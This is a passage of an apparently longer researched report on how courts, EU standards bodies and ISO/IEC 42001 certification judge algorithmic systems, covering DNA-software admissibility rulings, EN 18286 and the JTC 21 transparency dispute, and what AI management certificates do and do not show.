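In American federal courts, the judge decides whether the method behind contested scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear that evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges usually consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Compliance with ASB 018 is relevant to the question about standards.

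In Pennsylvania, police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether the mixed DNA on the gun included his. Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, analysed the data and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson asked the court to exclude the result, but in *United States v. Anderson*, Judge Brann (2023) refused and counted compliance with ASB 018 in the software's favour.

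Brann's evidence of compliance was a document in which Cybergenetics went through the standard paragraph by paragraph. A later edition, Cybergenetics' *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), is nine pages long. Anderson's lawyers disputed one clause, about testing the software's settings on fresh data. Brann answered that the sentence they relied on came from an annex of "supporting information", but ASB 018 labels that annex normative, so it is part of the requirements. He was probably still right to discount the sentence, because it describes a practice without requiring it. But to find that Cybergenetics had met the clause itself, he relied on the company's own statement that it tests new software on a variety of data, and noted that Anderson had not refuted this.

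The appeals court upheld the decision in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) wrote that Anderson's disagreements with the company's compliance summary were a matter for cross-examination at trial. But Anderson had pleaded guilty after losing the motion, so no jury considered the answers the company's founder gave when Anderson's lawyers questioned him at the hearing. The lawyers never obtained TrueAllele's source code, though Anderson did get a description of the algorithm, which the defendants scored by COMPAS did not.

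Compliance was probably not decisive. The government also presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and one of these found a false positive rate of 0.005%. Cybergenetics had run the DNA data through five programs made by others, which gave similar ratios. This is better evidence about the gun than any compliance document. The weaknesses that Jin and colleagues found concern STRmix reports, so they do not show that TrueAllele's validation was poor.

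Courts have also given weight to guidelines other than ASB 018. In *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that had excluded STRmix evidence. The court relied partly on the Michigan State Police laboratory's use of guidelines from an FBI-sponsored working group. A New York court had found adherence to the same group's guidelines persuasive for the program FST, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now Defunct DNA Testing Method*. The city's laboratory had stopped using FST by the time the Second Circuit upheld that decision.

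### When a limit keeps evidence out

San Diego police found a gun in a car in which Francisco Ortiz was a passenger. The police laboratory's analyst judged that five people had left DNA on the gun, and STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 542 million against Ortiz. The laboratory had validated the program for up to five contributors. Judge Curiel excluded the evidence in June 2024 because the sample probably contained DNA from at least six.

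The defence expert, Krane, counted 12 variants at each of several locations, which implies at least six people. The analyst thought two of the 12 were false signals. He also did not know that a mother and daughter, who would share variants, had been in the car. The sample was small, and each repeated test had used up some of it. In a study of 31 laboratories, analysts undercounted the people in 64% of five-person samples and in every six-person sample.

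Prosecutors replied that a wrong count generally makes STRmix less likely to include someone. Curiel noted that none of their studies had tested this for six-person samples, and that San Diego's own validation of five-person samples had produced some false inclusions when analysts counted too few people. He added that the laboratory would have had no reason to reject six-person samples if the count did not matter. He cited the FBI-sponsored group's guideline that laboratories should test a range of contributor numbers to define the software's limits, but he did not cite ASB 018.

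The ruling shows why it matters whether laboratories test the software together with its users. San Diego had a clear limit of five contributors, but applying it depended on an analyst's estimate of how many people had contributed to a sample. In San Diego's validation, the analyst got that estimate wrong for 45% of the five-person samples. The limit offers little protection if analysts regularly mistake six contributors for five.

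Other judges have excluded evidence for similar reasons. In 2019 Judge Orrick rejected a result from a program called Bullet because the laboratory had validated it for up to four contributors and the sample might have contained DNA from five. In March 2025 a New York court excluded DNA from a comforter that six relatives had used. The reasons included gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a brief by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues supporting the defendant. The government appealed. But courts have admitted such evidence in most of the published rulings that the judges in these cases cite.

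### Edelman's argument

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, argued that courts come to treat an organisation's formal procedures as evidence that it obeys the law. She set out the argument most fully in *Working Law* (2016), a book about employment discrimination. Civil rights law left it unclear what employers had to do, so they adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. Some of these changed little, which Edelman called symbolic compliance. Judges first mentioned the procedures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually deferred to them without asking whether they worked, so employers helped to define the law that governed them.

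Forensic scientists have voiced a similar fear about standards. Jin and colleagues quote a 2020 article in which Geoffrey Morrison, Cedric Neumann and Patrick Geoghegan warn that a court may mistake conformity to a "vacuous standard" for scientific validity.

Much of the Anderson case fits Edelman's account. Manufacturers had a say in the standard, the software's maker wrote the evidence that it complied, and the judge accepted that evidence. No statute required him to presume that compliant software is reliable, whereas EU law creates a similar presumption for high-risk AI that meets harmonised standards. The government had the burden of proof, yet in practice Anderson had to disprove the company's statements.

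But Brann did examine the clause that Anderson disputed, and he also had measured error rates. Curiel went well beyond the procedure and examined the signals in a single sample. Edelman described a change over decades and across many cases, which a handful of rulings can't confirm or refute. These rulings suggest, though, that judges readily defer on whether a program is sound in general, but look more closely when a defendant can point to a specific limit that the laboratory has exceeded.

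The vague wording of ASB 018 may disadvantage defendants, because the standard does not require laboratories to state their limits. A laboratory that writes "no more than five contributors" gives the defence a reason to have evidence excluded, while one that advises analysts to "exhibit caution" gives a much weaker reason. More candid laboratories are therefore more likely to lose evidence in court. New York's employers face a similar choice when a bias audit turns out badly, because publishing it helps anyone who wants to sue.

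## European standards for high-risk AI

In the DNA cases, American judges decided how much weight to give a standard. The European Union's AI Act partly settles this in advance by giving companies that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Private organisations write these standards, so their content and authorship have become a political issue.

### From a legal duty to a presumption

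Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider of high-risk AI, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document the system, make it keep logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. These articles do not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups.

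Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by stating the results it wants in law, as "essential requirements", and leaving the technical detail to standards. The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and replaced that request in 2025 with one based on the final law. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the drafts, and the national bodies appoint its experts. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national body during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.

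A harmonised standard comes with an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that maps its clauses to articles of the law. Providers need this map because following the standard gives them a presumption of conformity only for the legal duties its clauses cover.

The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Standards remain voluntary, so a provider can meet the Act by other means, but it then has to show that those means are adequate.

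Relying on a cited standard gives a manufacturer a presumption of compliance, which an authority can rebut with evidence. The European Commission overstated this effect in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, when it wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority must require changes to a system that complies with the law but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

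### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration, courts, critical infrastructure | The provider |
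| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside inspection, such as many medical devices | The body that inspects the product under existing law |

Standards make the most immediate difference in biometrics, where a provider that applies them in full can avoid an outside inspection. The hiring-software company may assess itself with or without a standard, but using one puts it in a stronger position if an authority later questions the result.

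A welfare model like Amsterdam's or a risk score like COMPAS would generally belong in the first row. Its provider would carry out a first-party audit, as American crime laboratories do when they validate DNA software. Outsiders would learn of a weak assessment only if an authority asked for the documents or something went wrong.

### EN 18286, clause by clause

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

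CEN-CENELEC's announcement *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard gives companies a clearer route to show that they meet the Act, especially Article 17. This is a more modest claim than its statement that "This standard changes everything".

A catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reproduces part of the draft that went out for comment in October 2025. The final wording may differ, but the draft's structure follows Article 17 closely. The table below pairs the draft's main clauses with the duties they appear to address. Annex ZA contains the authoritative pairing.

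| Clause in the draft | What the provider can presume under Article 17 | What remains open about the hiring software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | It has a written strategy and has chosen a means of meeting each duty | Whether the chosen means are good enough |
| 4.5 Documented information; 7.3 Communication | It has systems for keeping records and dealing with authorities | Whether the records reveal what an authority would need to know |
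| 5.3 Roles; 7.1 Resources; 7.2 Competence | It has assigned responsibilities and manages its resources | Whether the people in charge decide well |
| 8.1 Actions to address risks | It has a process for managing risks | Whether the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable |
| 8.3 Design and development; 8.4 Verification and validation | It has procedures for designing and testing the software | Whether the software ranks applicants accurately |
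| 8.5 Data management | It has procedures for collecting and handling data | Whether the data resemble the people who will apply |
| 9.3 Changes to AI systems | It has a procedure for managing modifications | Whether the retrained version treats women as the old one did |
| 9.4 Post-market monitoring | It has a system for following the product in use | Whether employers send back data that would reveal a problem |
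| 9.5 Reporting serious incidents | It has a procedure for telling the authorities | Whether staff recognise discrimination as an incident |

The middle column contains process claims. The questions in the last column fall mostly under Articles 9 to 15, and EN 18286 requires the provider to have a strategy for those articles but does not supply the answers. Clause 4.4.3.1 of the draft lets the provider choose among cited harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, and "other technical specifications or solutions". In one of CEN's examples, a maker of fall detectors uses a technical solution it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment. This maker could satisfy EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its detector is accurate.

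The drafters narrowed the meanings of "quality" and "requirement". "Quality" means compliance with regulatory requirements, and the draft notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which also covers customers' expectations. A "requirement" is an expectation that someone has stated and made obligatory, and the drafters removed ISO's reference to expectations that are "generally implied". For example, applicants' expectation that a person will read their applications counts only if a regulation supports it.

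The draft is more specific about fundamental rights than most management standards are. It defines harm to include interference with a person's rights, and a serious incident to include a breach of legal obligations that protect those rights. But a note suggests only that checks on risks to rights "can include" consulting affected people, testing in real conditions or independent expert review. The annex on consultation is informative, so its contents are not requirements. A provider that wanted to do little could read these passages as permissively as Jin and colleagues read the DNA standard.

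It is also uncertain whether the presumption covers Article 17. Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, attaches the presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 and to certain duties for general-purpose models. Article 17 is in a separate section on providers' duties. The Commission acts as if the presumption covers it. It included Article 17 in its request and considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, could give a presumption under that article. It rejected that standard because the standard uses a different concept of risk. A lawyer arguing against a provider could still claim that the presumption does not extend to Article 17. This may matter little in practice, since a company that had carried out every clause of the relevant standard would have good evidence of compliance even without a presumption.

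EN 18286 is an awkward fit for the checklist the Commission uses to judge harmonised standards. Under that checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has clauses on competence and resources because Article 17 regulates the company. Most of the other AI standards are supposed to concern the system itself, so EN 18286 is a poor guide to what they will look like.

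### Risk, bias and the postponed deadlines

Two other standards in the series would help the hiring-software company more. One, prEN 18228, covers managing risk and corresponds to Article 9. The other, prEN 18283, covers managing bias and supports the Article 10 duty to examine data for bias that could lead to discrimination. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

When CEN prepared EN 18286 for public comment in October 2025, prEN 18228, the risk management standard, was still a working draft. CEN-CENELEC described EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the Act, so the risk and bias standards were both unfinished in the summer of 2026. A provider that follows the drafts gains no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the standards.

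EN 18286 uses definitions from prEN 18228, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For fundamental rights, severity depends on how many people a system affects, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the people affected are under 18 or otherwise especially vulnerable. The definition does not imply a numerical scale, which is sensible because nobody has a convincing way to add up lost job interviews and breaches of privacy. But two providers could follow the same definition, assess the same software and reach different conclusions.

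In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against the Commission's checklist. Its criteria include that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. The Commission reported problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. By February 2026 it was "aware and concerned" about delays and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission was not planning to do so and said it might publish guidance to fill the gap.

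EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its second recital refers to the delayed preparation of standards. The lawmakers had a practical reason, since companies would otherwise have had to redesign products without knowing what the standards would require. But private committees' slow work had helped to delay public protections that legislators had already approved, and a company that expected the standards to be costly would have had little reason to hurry them.

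No provider of hiring software has yet had to rely on the presumption of conformity, because the duties do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore not yet clear whether authorities will check that a provider's procedures work or simply accept them, as Edelman found American courts did.

### Can a standard protect a fundamental right?

Critics object that fundamental rights need case-by-case balancing. A court that hears a privacy complaint considers what the state or company wants to achieve, how far it intrudes, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. The Dutch court that struck down the legislation behind SyRI reasoned this way. A committee writing standards for every hiring tool, exam monitor and credit score in Europe can't know those facts in advance. Critics also say committees avoid hard choices about values, because their members have to reach consensus and it is easier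 to agree that a provider should "consider" a risk than to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), who defend the standards, reply that nobody can check whether a duty has been met without a standard. An inspector who has only the phrase "appropriate accuracy" has no agreed way to test a product, and a provider can't know beforehand whether the product will pass. They add that sector-specific standards can supply the thresholds that a general standard leaves out.

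Software that monitors students for signs of cheating during exams, a listed high-risk use, illustrates both positions. Suppose 10,000 students take an exam, 200 of them cheat, and the provider can choose between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheats flagged | 150 of 200 (75%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Honest students flagged | 98 of 9,800 (1%) | 490 of 9,800 (5%) |
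| Correct overall | 98.5% | 95.0% |

Software that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would be correct for 98% of students, which is better than setting B. A general standard can prevent a provider from relying on such a figure by requiring it to report both kinds of error, test on students whose data it did not use for training, and explain its choice of measure. An inspector can check all of this. Defenders are right that the legal duty alone would leave the provider free to advertise 98% accuracy and report nothing else.

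The standard would still not determine which setting is "appropriate". Setting B flags 40 more cheats and 392 more honest students. If a flag means that a teacher watches the recording, B may be the better choice. If it means automatic failure, even the 98 honest students flagged under setting A seem too many. The school usually decides what happens after a flag, so the provider cannot know which setting is appropriate when it assesses the product.

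A standard for exam software could limit wrongful flags to 1% of honest students, which would rule out B. An inspector could enforce that limit, as Bisconti and Galisai suggest. But a standards committee would have decided, for schools with very different penalties, that catching 40 more cheats is not worth the extra accusations. The threshold makes that value judgement checkable but doesn't justify leaving it to the committee.

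Bias is even harder, because someone must first choose between conflicting criteria, as in the COMPAS and Amsterdam cases. A general standard can define the measures and require the provider to justify its choice, but it could hardly prescribe one measure for every sector, since different mistakes matter in detention, lending and medical screening. A fixed ratio also could not settle whether hiring software discriminates illegally, because EU law, like American law, allows some practices that disadvantage one group, provided they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

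The need for case-by-case balancing is, however, a weaker objection to standards than some critics think. A standard could set a minimum that every product must meet and leave judges free to demand more, which Article 82 allows. Legislatures similarly set blood alcohol limits for drivers without claiming that everyone below the limit drives safely, and police can still stop a sober driver who swerves. But authorities with few staff may treat the minimum as the whole duty, because the presumption of conformity gives them a lawful reason to close a case.

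### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify them from interviews, social media and public documents. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) counted 23 people from academia (16% of its sample) and 13 from civil society (9%). The group named Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the companies deeply involved, and accused them of steering the work towards permissive standards that risked "hollowing out" the Act.

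The European Commission described the makeup of the experts differently. A questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness found that more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

These figures may be compatible. Academia and civil society make up 25% of the Observatory's sample, so the Commission's figure requires public authorities and "independents" to account for at least another quarter. A self-employed consultant might call himself independent, while the Observatory might want to know which companies pay him. Social media would also more easily reveal people who advertise their role, while a questionnaire misses those who don't answer. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the questionnaire results are behind a login.

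The Commission also argues that industry should help write the standards, because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the standards' main users. These are good reasons to include industry, but they don't determine how much influence it should have over questions such as what level of risk to job applicants is acceptable. In its opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's office noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

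Civil society has a stronger presence in JTC 21 than a headcount suggests. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, provides the convenor of the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and therefore for EN 18286. The groups with a formal role in European standardisation receive EU money, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but this has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process and a lack of specialist skills. They also cannot vote on the final text, because only the national standards bodies have votes.

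Neither count shows that companies weakened a particular clause. That would require comparing successive drafts with the comments that changed them. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing other participants' identities or affiliations. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade unions publish to widen participation, refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body because the projects are confidential.

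### Free access to cited standards

EU courts have gradually come to treat harmonised standards more like ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone used in an Irish building, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It reasoned partly that the Commission monitors the drafting closely and decides whether to cite the finished standard.

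If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but national standards bodies sell them and rely on the income. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of the two organisations. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens need to know the rules that have legal effects for them.

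The ruling gives people a right to request cited standards from the Commission. Standards are still sold, and the online reseller iTeh offers EN 18286. Requests can be slow. A lawyer who asked for a list of standards on 31 May 2024 had to ask the Commission to reconsider in November, and it replied in 2025 with *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001*.

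The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. It argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, so the ruling doesn't apply to them, and that releasing preparatory content would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. A job applicant can therefore obtain EN 18286 now that it has legal force, but not the record of why its drafters made consultation optional. The public enquiry only partly makes up for this, because outsiders can comment only on a nearly finished draft, after members have made many of the important choices.

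### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first took its concerns to the European Commission. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standardisation that all participants must respect, and said the Commission was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, release minutes and working documents, improve the balance of interests, and make consultants name their clients.

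Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September 2025. She found it hard to reconcile the Commission's denial of responsibility with the court rulings that give it a central role. The Commission then changed its emphasis and accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They advise on the law and look for problems early, but do not vote or write text.

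The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every expert who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts, but the complainant had mainly asked for disclosure. A company's engineer could stay on the committee under a rule that only required publishing the company's name. The Commission replied that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. A list of names seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards, though minutes that quoted long passages of a draft might.

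In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiry and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. Their main examples were a website, a LinkedIn group and the trade unions' newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people who want to join the work, but they don't show which positions each participant argued for.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

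Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, subjected their work to "meaningful substantive review", and was working to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that transparency is important when drafting measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

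The Commission can reasonably treat the Ombudsman's decision as support for its conduct. The decision is less of an endorsement of CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman cannot investigate private organisations. Her suggestions are not binding, and any change they prompt would come too late for EN 18286. But if the Commission acts on them before JTC 21 finishes the risk and bias standards, outsiders may be able to find out who is deciding how much risk a provider can accept on an applicant's behalf.

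## Certificates for AI management: ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary management system standard that any organisation can use, whatever its size. Companies that wanted a certificate for their AI could therefore seek one before the EU's harmonised standards were ready. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and the software company ServiceNow have obtained certificates. The certification body BSI advertises on its sales page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, that more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certification.

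### What the standard requires

Suppose a firm sells software that compares a new bank customer's selfie with their passport photograph. The norm is that the firm should develop and sell this software responsibly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 42001, sets out in full the criteria used as a proxy for that norm.

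The firm's top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The firm must decide how to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess the risks of its software and plan how to treat them. In a separate impact assessment, it must consider what the software's use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals (including a customer whom the software wrongly rejects), groups and society. A designated manager must then accept any remaining risk. The firm must also audit itself at planned intervals, and top managers must review the results.

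An annex lists 38 controls, such as a channel for staff to report concerns and records of where data came from. The firm compares them with its own controls and writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each one. It can exclude a control that is unnecessary according to its risk assessment, unless a law or contract requires that control, and it can add controls of its own.

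ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. Its guidance suggests that the firm define "acceptable error rates" itself and test the software against them. If the software fails, the guidance recommends that the firm reconsider the software's intended use or manage the deficiency, but does not advise against selling it. In one example, a company picks a target for the F1 score, a single figure that combines false alarms and misses. One score for all customers could hide a high error rate for one group, as in Gender Shades.

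The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and requires the firm to look for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. The firm must also consider consequences for other people, but it decides how much risk to them is acceptable. The European Commission found this concept of risk unsuitable for the AI Act. The certification body DQS tells customers that the standard "does not by itself confer compliance with the AI Act". The name of SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian edition of the standard, could still mislead buyers because its prefix "EN" marks a European standard but not necessarily a harmonised one.

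### How a firm earns a certificate

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, and, since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, an additional standard for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation body, includes many clauses from both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies seeking accreditation.

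The firm first proposes a scope, which sets out the activities, sites and AI systems that its management system covers. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors read the firm's documents to see how it has designed the management system and whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the firm has put the system into practice and "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch them work and sample records. They may do more, but the rules do not require them to run the software on test cases.

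If the auditors find a major failure to meet the standard, the certification body must verify that the firm has corrected it before issuing a certificate. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once each calendar year until a full recertification audit in the third year. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from samples, but the public seldom sees it because the certification body must keep the report confidential unless the firm agrees to release it.

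ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), requires each auditor to have four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. A certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, conduct their internal audits, or outsource the certification audit. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If it can't audit the management system properly without that material, it must postpone the audit until it gets access.

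These are sensible rules, although one year is a short time to learn how to judge a company's bias tests. The certification body must also have insurance or equivalent cover for harm caused by a client's failure to meet the standard. ISO and IEC specify that "this is not product liability".

### Reading one certificate

The two-page *Certificate of Registration* (2025) from A-LIGN, an American certification body, certifies Automation Anywhere, a company that sells software for automating office work. The certificate is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028.

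The certificate covers the company's AI management system "supporting" all its AI-based automation products. These include features built on other companies' language models, such as those supplied through Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The scope specifies that the company hosts the products in cloud environments it manages, so a customer who wanted to run the software on its own servers would have to ask whether the certificate still applied. The certificate lists one location, the headquarters in San Jose, California, and the participating departments there.

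It also gives the version and date of the statement of applicability (1.2, from June 2025) but not its contents, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate which of the 38 controls the company excluded, or why. The small print says the certificate "shall in no way imply" that A-LIGN has certified the company's products, processes or services.

A buyer could infer from the certificate that, in October 2025, A-LIGN decided that Automation Anywhere's system for managing the AI in the products described met ISO/IEC 42001, with the controls the company had selected. This is a claim about process, which is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether anyone at the company is responsible for AI risks. It does not show how often the software makes mistakes. It also does not establish that the company obeys the law, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

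### How companies describe their certificates

Automation Anywhere said in its press release that the certification "covers all AI-based automation software products, service offerings, and solutions" delivered to its customers. This list closely follows the certificate's scope but leaves out the words specifying that the management system is what was certified. The company also presented the certificate as validating its commitment to "ethical, transparent, and secure AI systems".

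Other companies go further. Jitterbit (2025) announced that its "AI-infused Harmony platform" had achieved certification, although the standard has no requirements for platforms. ServiceNow invites customers to rely on "certified AI services" but explains in a footnote that the certification covers only its management system. A heading in UiPath's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 ushers in a new era of trusted agentic automation* reads "Total validation = fully trusted AI". In the same article, UiPath reasonably warns that certificates with a narrow scope leave gaps.

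AWS is more careful. Its page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes the certificate as covering its "AI management process over a specified scope of services", and warns customers that using those services does not make them certified too. Schellman, an American certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. When AWS announced it in November 2024, it covered four services, including Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later AWS passed its first surveillance audit with "no findings", according to Patil, who manages compliance at AWS, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Schellman could have reached that result whatever Transcribe's error rate for speakers with a particular accent. Yet Patil refers readers to a list of "AWS services that are certified", although the certificate covers the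 process for managing them.

Schellman also certified Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic (2025) called the certificate independent validation that it had "implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying and reducing risks, a claim close to what a management audit can support. Schellman issued both this certificate and the first AWS one before ISO/IEC 42006 set specific rules for AI auditors.

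Certification bodies' contracts must forbid clients to imply that a product is certified, and surveillance auditors must check how clients refer to their certificates. If a client makes a misleading claim, the certification body can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, or publish the violation. But buyers can't rely much on this enforcement, since announcements like Jitterbit's and ServiceNow's remained online in 2026.

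### Two valid certificates

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the passport software, and each holds a valid certificate from an honest and careful certification body. Both decided that their software should wrongly reject no more than 3% of genuine customers. Firm B also set a limit of 4% for every age group, because older people may look less like their passport photographs. Each firm then tested its software on 10,000 genuine customers.

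| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers under 70 wrongly rejected | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| Customers aged 70 or over wrongly rejected | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| All customers wrongly rejected | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 210 of 10,000 (2.1%) |
| Meets the firm's own limits | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate | Valid | Valid |

Firm A's software is four times as likely as Firm B's to turn away an older customer, but a bank comparing the two certificates would see no difference. An audit could even make Firm A look better. If Firm B's rate for older customers rose to 5%, it would exceed its own limit and have to explain why to the auditors, while Firm A, at 12%, would still meet its only limit. American crime laboratories that state the limits of their DNA software run a similar risk in court.

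A good auditor might still question Firm A about its older customers. The standard's guidance recommends that an impact assessment consider groups with specific needs, including elderly people, and under ISO/IEC 42006 auditors must make sure that the client has identified the necessary controls. If Firm A had never considered older customers, the auditor could record a failure. But Firm A could answer that it had considered them, that these customers could open an account at a branch instead, and that a manager had accepted the remaining risk. The auditor would then have little basis in the standard for insisting on 4%.

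The bank would learn more by asking each firm for its statement of applicability, its test criteria and its results by age group.

### Power's argument

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offered a general explanation for audits of this kind in *The Audit Society* (1997). In his account, political demands for accountability spread auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental protection. Auditors could not watch every operation or lesson, and experts disagreed about what good work was, so auditors examined the organisation's own systems for checking its work. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations in turn reshaped their work so that it left records an auditor could inspect. Power worried that the public expected more from such audits than auditors could deliver.

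Much of ISO/IEC 42001 fits this description. Auditors check whether the firm follows its own procedures, and the audit criteria include documents the firm wrote. According to the standard's introduction, an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". Firm A could produce plenty of such evidence and still reject just as many pensioners.

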